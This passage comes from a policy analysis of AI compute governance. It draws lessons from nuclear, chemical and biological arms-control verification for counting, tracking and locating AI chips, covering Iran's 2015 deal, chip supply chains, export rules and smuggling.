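Iraq joined the NPT and let the IAEA inspect the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. When inspectors returned after the 1991 war, the fuel was still there. Iraq had accounted correctly for the material it declared, but it had also been working on enrichment and bomb design, partly in undeclared buildings on the same site.

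The inspectors missed this work mainly because they weren't looking for it. For twenty years the IAEA had checked declared material at declared plants, one plant at a time. It could legally request special inspections elsewhere but did not use this power to search for secret plants. Even in April 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq declared only the material that the IAEA already knew about and omitted much larger amounts that it had acquired or produced in secret.

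Iraq also planned to use the time between inspections. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted they had intended to divert all their highly enriched uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990. They would have enriched some of it further and made it into metal by April 1991. The next inspection would have revealed the loss, but perhaps only after Iraq had a bomb. The Gulf War stopped the plan when it began in January 1991.

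After Iraq, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that inspectors had to check whether a declaration was complete as well as whether it was correct. North Korea was an early test. Its first declaration didn't match the inspectors' findings, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April the board reported it to the UN Security Council. Detecting the discrepancy early didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

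### Research, equipment and mines

The IAEA then asked states for information about the industry behind the plants. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is a standard text that each state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. A state that does so has to declare, among other things:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
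- the scale of work at each place that makes centrifuge rotor tubes, assembles centrifuges or makes other listed equipment
- the location, status and capacity of uranium mines, which ordinary safeguards leave out
- exports of listed equipment, every quarter
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state never declared. Enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium, which inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory can then measure how enriched the uranium is. Computing leaves no such residue, so although a data centre uses power and gives off heat, inspectors would find little once the owner had removed the chips.

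The Additional Protocol falls short of full monitoring of productive capacity. It bars inspectors from checking the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and they do not keep a running count of the rotors a state makes. If a state says it can't let them into an equipment factory, it only has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way. It can also ask for restrictions during a visit to protect commercial secrets. These terms made the protocol acceptable to more than 140 states.

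An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* claims that inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because they could have entered any building on the site. It is less certain that they would have prevented work at the enrichment plants Iraq was building elsewhere, because they would first have had to find them. According to Baker, inspectors rely largely on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate such sites.

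Baker finds no known major failure where states have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Part of this difference may come from which states have signed. The protocol is voluntary, and a government planning a secret programme has good reason not to join. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, applying it provisionally until early 2006 and again from January 2016 under a wider nuclear deal.

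### The 2015 agreement with Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits and closer monitoring in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for relief from sanctions. It reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It could enrich to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium and about 90% in a typical bomb. It also had to keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kg, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin.

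The IAEA was to monitor Iran's uranium from the mines and ore mills onwards for 25 years, and its production of centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years. A rotor is the thin tube that spins inside a centrifuge, and bellows are flexible joints between sections of the tube. Iran gave the IAEA an initial count of both and declared the machines that made them. Every centrifuge needs a rotor to work, so a reliable count of rotors gives the maximum number of working centrifuges, including hidden ones.

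The effect on breakout time follows from a formula much like the one for training compute:

T = W / (n × s)

W is the enrichment work needed for one significant quantity, measured in separative work units (SWU), n is the number of centrifuges and s is the work each one does in a year. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, performs about 0.9 SWU a year. The table shows how long 5,060 of these machines would take to make 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The times exclude reconnecting the machines and are based on waste containing 0.3%, 0.7% and 20% uranium-235 for the three materials respectively.

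| Starting material | Work needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| Uranium at 3.67% | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| Uranium at 60% | 60 SWU | 5 days |

Enriching uranium to just 3.67% takes almost three-quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, which is why the agreement limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. The 300 kg Iran could keep was only about a quarter of what one bomb would need, so most of the work would have had to start from natural uranium. On these assumptions, Iran would have needed just under a year to make enough for a bomb. Before the deal, it had tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 centrifuges running, and could have made enough in about two months. American officials gave similar estimates of two to three months without the deal and at least a year with it.

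The limits on centrifuges and uranium added these months. Monitoring of mines and rotors gave other governments reason to believe that Iran was not also building a secret plant, which would have made the estimate worthless. Iran would have needed unrecorded uranium, unrecorded rotors and somewhere to hide the machines. This is the best precedent for monitoring chip factories, and it worked for the few years it lasted, though that is a short trial. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and no evidence has emerged of a secret enrichment plant operating in those years.

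The weights of a strong AI model are something like partly enriched uranium, because a developer who has them may need far less compute to make the model dangerous than to train a new one from the beginning. Scher and colleagues allow for this by setting a lower limit on further training of existing models than on new ones. But nobody can remove every copy of a published model, whereas the parties to the Iran deal could remove most of the enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia.

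### What inspectors lost in 2021

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's extra monitoring. IAEA cameras kept running in the centrifuge workshops for a time, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed. The IAEA later concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows and uranium ore concentrate, and could not recover it. The phrase means that monitoring has been interrupted for so long that inspectors can no longer account for what happened during the break (Financial Express, *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*).

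Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and could count the centrifuges installed there, but they could not tell how many more Iran had made and put somewhere else. Even a small number would matter, because Iran had started enriching uranium to 60%. About 830 IR-1s could turn this uranium into material for one bomb in a month, as could about 165 advanced machines if each did five times as much work. Iran had well over 10,000 centrifuges installed by then, so to detect 165 hidden machines, inspectors would have needed a count of all its centrifuges accurate to about 1%.

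Inspectors lost access to the plants themselves in 2025. On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, before they could go, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA pulled out its inspectors at the end of the month. The strikes are thought to have destroyed or badly damaged the three operating plants (Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026)).

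Iran then had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month (Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026)). Commercial satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. They also showed activity at two of the bombed enrichment sites, but the IAEA couldn't say what it was for without going inside.

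By November 2026, after a second war that began in February, inspectors could visit only the nuclear power station at Bushehr. In a confidential report dated 13 November, the IAEA said it still didn't know the exact location of the fourth plant or whether it contained nuclear material (The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026)). The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but this reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran is making a bomb.

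Inspectors know even less about Iran's centrifuges than about its uranium, for which they at least have a figure from June 2025. In November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's centrifuge stocks, according to a Persian text of the latest report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. But Iran has supplied no information on its declared facilities and material apart from Bushehr. The IAEA therefore has no complete count of centrifuges from after February 2021, and it doesn't know how many survived the bombing.

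The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's government argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. This is partly an excuse, since Iran had cooperated poorly for years before any bombing. But it also reflects the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that an inspector's report on a site's contents will help an enemy attack it. With inspectors shut out, the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, The National reports.

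If monitors were shut out of chip factories for a year, their records would have a similar gap. While chip production is growing fast, the chips made that year could be a large share of the total. The gap would matter for less time than one in centrifuge records if AI chips last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues expect.

### Chemical plants

Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons it covers for every member. It required members to declare any plant that had made chemical weapons since 1946 and then destroy it or, with permission, convert it to peaceful work. Fourteen states declared 97 such plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. By July 2023, members had also destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared.

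A converted plant must be no easier to turn back to weapons than any other chemical works. This is a modest standard, because some ordinary works could make weapons fairly easily. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and can be made into mustard gas in one step. Factories use phosgene to make plastics, and armies used it to kill many thousands of soldiers in the First World War. The negotiators could not close the chemical industry, so they sorted it by risk:

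- The most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, have almost no civil use. Each state may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and testing protective equipment.
- Companies must report chemicals with some civil uses, such as thiodiglycol, above fairly low quantities.
- They must report chemicals with large civil uses, such as phosgene, above 30 tonnes a year.
- Works that make other organic chemicals must also report if their output is large, because they might be able to switch to weapons.

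The last group comes closest to capacity monitoring, since inspectors visit these plants because of what they could make. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) made 241 industry inspections in a typical year before the pandemic, and about 5,000 plants were open to inspection. If inspectors had been equally likely to visit each plant, each would have had about a 5% chance of a visit in a year and a 39% chance in ten years. In practice, they visit the riskier plants more often and many of the others hardly ever.

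These inspections may deter a company from making weapons in a declared plant, and they give governments a fairly good picture of the industry. They would be too infrequent for AI data centres, where a forbidden run could take a month. Any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspicious site, declared or not, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities, but its declaration was false. Other countries removed the declared chemicals by mid-2014, during a civil war, and destroyed most of them abroad. This was an achievement, since the government could otherwise have used them.

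But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW specialists found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and Syria amended its declaration about 20 times over the next decade. The specialists raised 26 problems and had settled only seven when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 other sites might have been connected to the programme.

Syrian forces had meanwhile continued to use chemical weapons. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, though the government denied carrying it out. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine attacks don't require a weapons factory, and because chlorine is used to purify drinking water, no government could ban it or count every cylinder.

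Inspectors verified the destruction of almost everything Syria declared, but they couldn't show that it had declared everything. Neither access to declared plants nor physical evidence of undeclared work solved this, because the government could keep changing its account. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria from more serious penalties.

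### Biological institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. A small office in Geneva helps members exchange information.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. At its height, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people in dozens of institutes and factories. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, officially made pesticides and fertiliser but had a designed capacity of about 300 tonnes of anthrax per production season.

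Foreign governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but did not know its scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The program's scale became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Three years later Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, left for the United States.

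British and American experts visited four of the institutes in January 1991. They saw huge fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts blocked parts of the tour and explained the rest as civilian work. The visitors left more suspicious, but without proof that the Soviet government would accept. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Further visits to civilian sites in both countries ended within a few years, because Russia would not open its military laboratories and American drug companies disliked having Russian inspectors in their plants.

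These Soviet plants were large and satellites could photograph them, but from outside they looked like part of a pharmaceutical industry. In Iraq, even inspectors who had been inside the plant at Al Hakam didn't recognize it as a biological weapons plant.

A smaller programme would be even harder to find. A government or group might need only kilograms of a dangerous microbe, compared with the tonnes of nerve agent an army would use. A brewery-sized fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and its operators can empty and sterilise it within a day or two. Many thousands of hospitals, universities and companies own suitable equipment. Accounting for material doesn't work either, because microbes multiply. With enough nutrients, one gram of bacteria becomes about a tonne after 20 doublings, which takes less than a day for many species. An inspector could account for every vial on a laboratory's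 list and still not know whether somebody had grown more.

Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system for the convention, based on declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Supporters replied that even weak inspections would make cheating harder and give governments a way to investigate suspicions. The Soviet case partly supports both sides. Declarations and routine visits probably could not have proved what Biopreparat was doing, but visitors in 1991 did find the civil explanations poor.

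### Which regime AI chips resemble

| Plant | Size | Easy to tell from ordinary industry | Civil use | Record of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uranium enrichment** | Large, but much smaller if the uranium is already partly enriched | Yes, once inside | A few states and companies | Good at declared plants; undeclared ones need tips |
| **Chemical works** | Medium to large | Partly | Thousands of sites | Good at destroying declared weapons; weak on false declarations |
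| **Biological laboratory or factory** | Small to large | No | Many thousands of sites | No verification system |
| **Advanced chip fab** | Very large | Yes | A few firms supply the world | Untested |
| **Data centre with a million H100s** | Very large | Yes, but not what its chips compute | Very wide | Untested |
| **Cluster of 1,000 H100s** | One ordinary building | Hardly | Very wide | Untested |

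Making AI chips most resembles making centrifuges. Few factories can do it, they depend on specialised equipment, and each chip, like each rotor, adds a known amount of capacity. Advanced chips may be easier to monitor in one way, because only a few firms can make them, whereas Iran learned to make rotors in ordinary-looking workshops.

Data centres resemble chemical plants. Many companies run them for ordinary business, and inspectors have to work out whether any of them is also being used for something forbidden. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, monitoring would be harder, and biological facilities would be a better comparison. Trained models are already like microbes in that anyone with a copy can make more.

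Researchers disagree about how useful the nuclear comparison is. Baker thinks it is useful because in both cases inspectors would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and check a whole country's stock of dual-use items. He roughly estimates that direct inspection would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, provided the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. He also expects governments to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they consider AI equally dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe's classification suggests the comparison is less useful, because it puts nuclear technology among the cases where states can accept close inspection and military AI among those where they can't.

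Both arguments have some merit because they concern different parts of the system. The nuclear precedent is fairly strong evidence that inspectors could count the output of a few chip factories, but much weaker evidence that thousands of businesses would accept nuclear-style inspections of what their computers do.

The NPT also exempts the two countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China, from putting all their nuclear material under safeguards, because they joined as recognised nuclear powers. The IAEA inspects only facilities it selects from those they offer, and they can withdraw material from its oversight. Neither country has ever accepted the kind of nationwide accounting that a limit on AI compute would require of both.

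## Tracking new AI chips from the factory to the data centre

Inspectors in Iran could work out the largest number of centrifuges the country could be running by counting rotors. They could count two parts of a leading AI chip in the same way, its main processor and the stacks of fast memory beside it. Only a few companies make either part, so supporters of capacity monitoring think that inspectors at a small number of factories could count nearly all new AI computing power. This is a reasonable expectation for chips made outside China, at least until they are sold, but much less so for the chips China makes for itself.

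### From wafer to finished chip

Making an advanced processor such as the one in Nvidia's H100 requires ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs regular servicing, so it is hard to move or run one without ASML noticing. Inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with the machines installed in each fab, then estimate how many wafers those machines could process in a month.

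A chip factory, or fab, prints a few dozen of these large processors at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. Probably only two or three plants run the "five-nanometre" generation of its process, which is used for most AI chips. Inspectors could count the wafers entering and leaving these plants and compare the counts with the machines' logs. They could also register the masks, the patterned plates that a fab needs for each chip design.

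A fab doesn't always know what finished product its customer's design is for. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts can stop a fab from examining the design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The bureau, which runs American export controls, had told fabs to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order a processor with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. To catch this, the fab and the packaging company have to compare transistor counts.

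SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Inspectors could count the stacks as they leave the factory. A packaging plant then joins the stacks to the processor. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten say no other company can match its scale or the share of its packages that work. The packaging plant is probably the best place to count, because parts from several companies arrive there and leave as a single product. After packaging, a testing company checks each chip. Each modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, so inspectors could record the key and serial number of every working chip before it is sold.

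### A gap in the memory count

The accounting would resemble the IAEA's method for plutonium. Suppose a packaging plant starts a quarter with 400,000 memory stacks, receives 6.5 million and ends with 500,000. It reports 740,000 finished chips with eight stacks each. Inspectors have also watched it destroy 20,000 spoiled chips, which had eight stacks each. (These numbers are invented.) The number of stacks unaccounted for is

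400,000 + 6,500,000 − 8 × (740,000 + 20,000) − 500,000 = 320,000

That is enough for 40,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days, forty times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

The fab's figures alone might not have aroused suspicion. Suppose the fab made 800,000 working processors, 50 from each of 16,000 wafers. It could hide 40,000 of them by reporting an average of 47.5 per wafer, because the share of processors that work often varies by more than that. Memory stacks arrive at the packaging plant already finished and tested, so a gap of 320,000 stacks is much harder to explain.

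The plant could still claim that it had spoiled another 40,000 chips or had put more memory in some of them, so inspectors would need to see the scrap and open a sample of finished chips. They would also need independent records, because a government that controlled every company in the chain could make all the records agree. At present the fab and the memory makers are separate companies, mostly in different countries.

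### After the factory gate

Tracking becomes harder once the chips are for sale. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders or distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. They describe ten ways of checking exported chips that they think the US government and companies could start using within about a year. The table combines two pairs of similar methods.

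| Method | What it could show | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tracing export documents** | Whether the papers for a shipment agree | Low | Forge them |
| **Inspecting the site** | Whether listed chips are in the building | High | Install dummy servers with false labels |
| **Inspecting by live video** | The same, without a visit | Medium | Stage or fake the video |
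| **Recalling random chips** | Whether chips are still in the country | High | Put the right serial number on another chip |
| **Timing a chip's replies** | Roughly where a running chip is | High | Take over the servers that do the timing |
| **Checking the customer** | Who really owns the buyer | Medium | Hide behind a complicated company structure |
| **Checking the customer's business** | Whether it plausibly needs the chips | Low | Set up a convincing front company |
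| **Auditing cloud providers** | How much computing each customer gets | Medium | Spread the work over several providers |

Recalls would depend on a registry of chips and their owners, like the one in Shavit's scheme. The US government would pick chips from it at random, and owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. If an owner of 10,000 chips had secretly sold 1,000 of them, a request for 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect recalls to disrupt data centres much, because operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about nine a year for every 2,000 chips in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips.

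Timing works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its secret key to prove its identity in the reply. The chip can be no farther away than

distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds is therefore at most 400 km away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but making it seem nearer is harder. Monitors have to base the calculation on the fastest possible connection, since a private fibre line can be much quicker than the public internet. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million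 to $12.5 million a year. The method can't find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship.

In-person inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the group set up dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers to replace those it had already shipped. One defendant allegedly attended an inspection pretending to be an assistant from a local law firm. To detect such dummies, inspectors would have to switch equipment on and check its cryptographic key rather than rely on its label.

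The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, and they have not tested the methods. They made the ratings with smugglers, shell companies and state-linked buyers in mind. Under a treaty, the government that controls the data centre, the customs office and the network cables might be the one cheating. A "high" rating for a timing check seems generous in those conditions.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objected that tracking chips was infeasible at scale, easy to fool and a security risk in itself. Nvidia has since developed software for tracking chips, which weakens the objection about scale. Hoefer also pointed out that a chip in Singapore might be used by an American company or by a firm with ties to China. Location checks can't show who is using a chip, so auditors would also need to look at cloud providers' customers. Under an audit, a provider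 would report each customer's total FLOP.

### Legal duties in late 2026

American law already requires some of this monitoring, but its aim is to keep advanced chips from China and a few other countries rather than limit training runs.

Under the 2025 rule, fabs must report every quarter how many advanced chips they sold to certain designers. But it exempts designers on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent, Alphabet. The reports therefore leave out most of the world's leading AI chips.

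A wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide computing power above a set limit to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a customer could stay just within the American limit and still break the draft treaty's ban.

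Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user's parent company is American and the seller files monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the buyer, destination, model and quantity. The list doesn't mention serial numbers, so the reports would not be a chip registry. The rule also tightens controls on fabs that work for unapproved designers. But it ended a scheme for trusted data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. Its members had to keep inventories and report twice a year.

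By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would direct the government to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chip companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be impossible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

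Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the world total. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Fleet Intelligence can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only in Nvidia's two newest generations, and that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start. The data go to Nvidia, so a rival government would have little reason to rely on them.

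Other governments have begun to ask for similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. The two figures can be checked against each other. A site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw more than ten megawatts when busy, and if it never draws more than three, some of the chips may be somewhere else.

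Nearly all these duties concern chips sent abroad. China cannot use them to count the chips inside the United States, which has more of them than any other country. A treaty between the two countries would require such a count.

### How many chips get away

Smugglers usually obtain chips legally in a third country, often through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That would be some 32,000 chips at about $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in 2025.

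Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would have been about 10% of the country's AI training capacity, although higher estimates put the share at 40%. Even the lower figure is large for a monitor, because if the chips were H100s, they could fill 140 clusters, each able to reach the draft treaty's limit in a month.

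The charges in the Super Micro case concern chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A US senator's office has cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions over $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The senator's bill, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give informers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Allied inspectors in Germany offered informers at most 2.5% of the value of what was found.

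These losses show that many chips get past export controls, but they are weaker evidence that a treaty would fail. The Bureau of Industry and Security is a small agency with no chip registry, and China's government has not agreed to help it. With a complete registry from the packaging plant onwards, monitors would know which chips had disappeared and who had last held them, though they might still be unable to recover the chips.

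### Chips made in China

China could avoid a count of chips made at TSMC without building a secret fab, because it already has fabs of its own. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese company SMIC made seven-nanometre chips in 2022 with older deep-ultraviolet machines, by printing each fine pattern in several simpler steps. Counting the newer extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines would not reveal those chips.

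China's own production may already be substantial. CSIS projected that the country would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones, and that 1.9 million of them would be Huawei's. If each Huawei chip did half as much computation as an H100, together they could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in thirty days, 1,000 times the draft treaty's limit. Outsiders may find these forecasts hard to check, because CSIS also expected China to conceal how many chips its fabs could make and what share of them worked.

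Memory may not remain a reliable check either. In September 2025 Huawei said its next AI chips would use its own high-bandwidth memory. If Chinese companies can make that memory in large quantities, inspectors at SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will not see it.

The narrow supply chain that makes monitoring attractive runs mostly through the United States and its partners. American officials could probably get a good count of TSMC's chips but would need China's permission to count SMIC's. China would want its own access to TSMC, which is in Taiwan, a territory China claims. Export controls also give China a strong reason to build a complete supply chain of its own. The proposed Match Act would strengthen that reason by requiring American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). These controls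 may slow China down for years, but a treaty monitor would eventually have a second supply chain to watch.

### A secret fab

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab for frontier chips is infeasible today. This is plausible, although they don't work out how small a useful one could be. The builder would need EUV machines from ASML, or many older machines and the skill to use them for work they weren't designed to do. It would also need thousands of other tools, very pure water and chemicals, and experienced engineers, and people would notice if those engineers left other companies.

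At 50 working processors per wafer, 1,000 H100-class chips take only 20 wafers, while a large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. A cheat could therefore manage with a tiny production line, if it could get one to work. Taking 20 wafers from an existing, uninspected fab would be much easier, so for low compute limits, having inspectors in every known fab matters more than searching for unknown ones.

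A Chinese EUV machine would change this assessment. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype and hoped to make five-nanometre chips in 2026 and produce them in volume in 2027, though companies often miss such dates. If Huawei succeeds, ASML's delivery records will no longer cover every EUV machine. Better algorithms would also make cheating easier, because simpler chips from an older and smaller plant might be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that even a small fab would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

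### Older chips and gaming cards

A registry that starts at the packaging plant would leave out chips already sold, including smuggled ones. Governments would have to find those chips separately until they wore out.

Consumer hardware is a more lasting problem. Gaming cards can train AI models, but they use ordinary graphics memory, so a count of high-bandwidth memory would miss them. In principle, 5,000 cards with a fifth of the speed of an H100 could match 1,000 H100s, although their smaller memory and slower connections would waste much of that speed on a large model. Shops sell such cards to millions of people, so registering each one would be impractical. Regulators could instead limit how fast cards can exchange data, or watch for bulk purchases.

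*If Anyone Builds It* treats a ban on new AI chips as the alternative if tracking fails, but inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip. They could recognise today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, though designers could change both.

### Testing the count

The evidence for capacity monitoring is strongest for chips made outside China, from the fab to the end of testing. A few companies do this work, each already keeps detailed records, and comparing those records can reveal errors. Nobody has yet combined them into a single account, but a trial could do so within a year. TSMC, the three memory makers and a testing company would give a neutral auditor sealed figures for one quarter, while a separate team tried to remove a few thousand chips unnoticed. The trial would show how many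 chips must go missing before the auditor can distinguish the loss from ordinary waste.

A fair test of tracking for chips on sale would be to register one large batch at the packaging plant and try to locate every chip two years later. Checking China's output is harder because inspectors would need China's permission. If Chinese and American inspectors each counted a month's production at one of the other country's fabs, both countries would learn whether such visits can give a reliable figure without exposing trade secrets. Without such visits, other governments have to estimate China's production from company announcements, leaks and intelligence.

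## Finding AI chips outside the declared stock

The case for monitoring capacity is weakest on how to find AI chips sold before a register began. Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence on this comes mainly from Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips and where the large data centres are, and from Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images.

### Located and unlocated chips

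According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15% of them. These totals are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Under Epoch AI's definition in *AI Chip Owners*, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The 15% figure is also older than the 20.2 million figure. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, when Epoch had found about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million, at 13 large American sites. By the end of March 2026, Epoch had located 5.2 million of 20.2 million, or 26%. Epoch's newest estimate, in the *Methodology* for its data-centre database, is 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database then covered 96 sites.

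The number of chips with no known location may have grown even as their share fell. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grew that fast after March, it reached about 37 million H100-equivalents by December. About 20 million of those would then have had no known location, up from 15 million in March.

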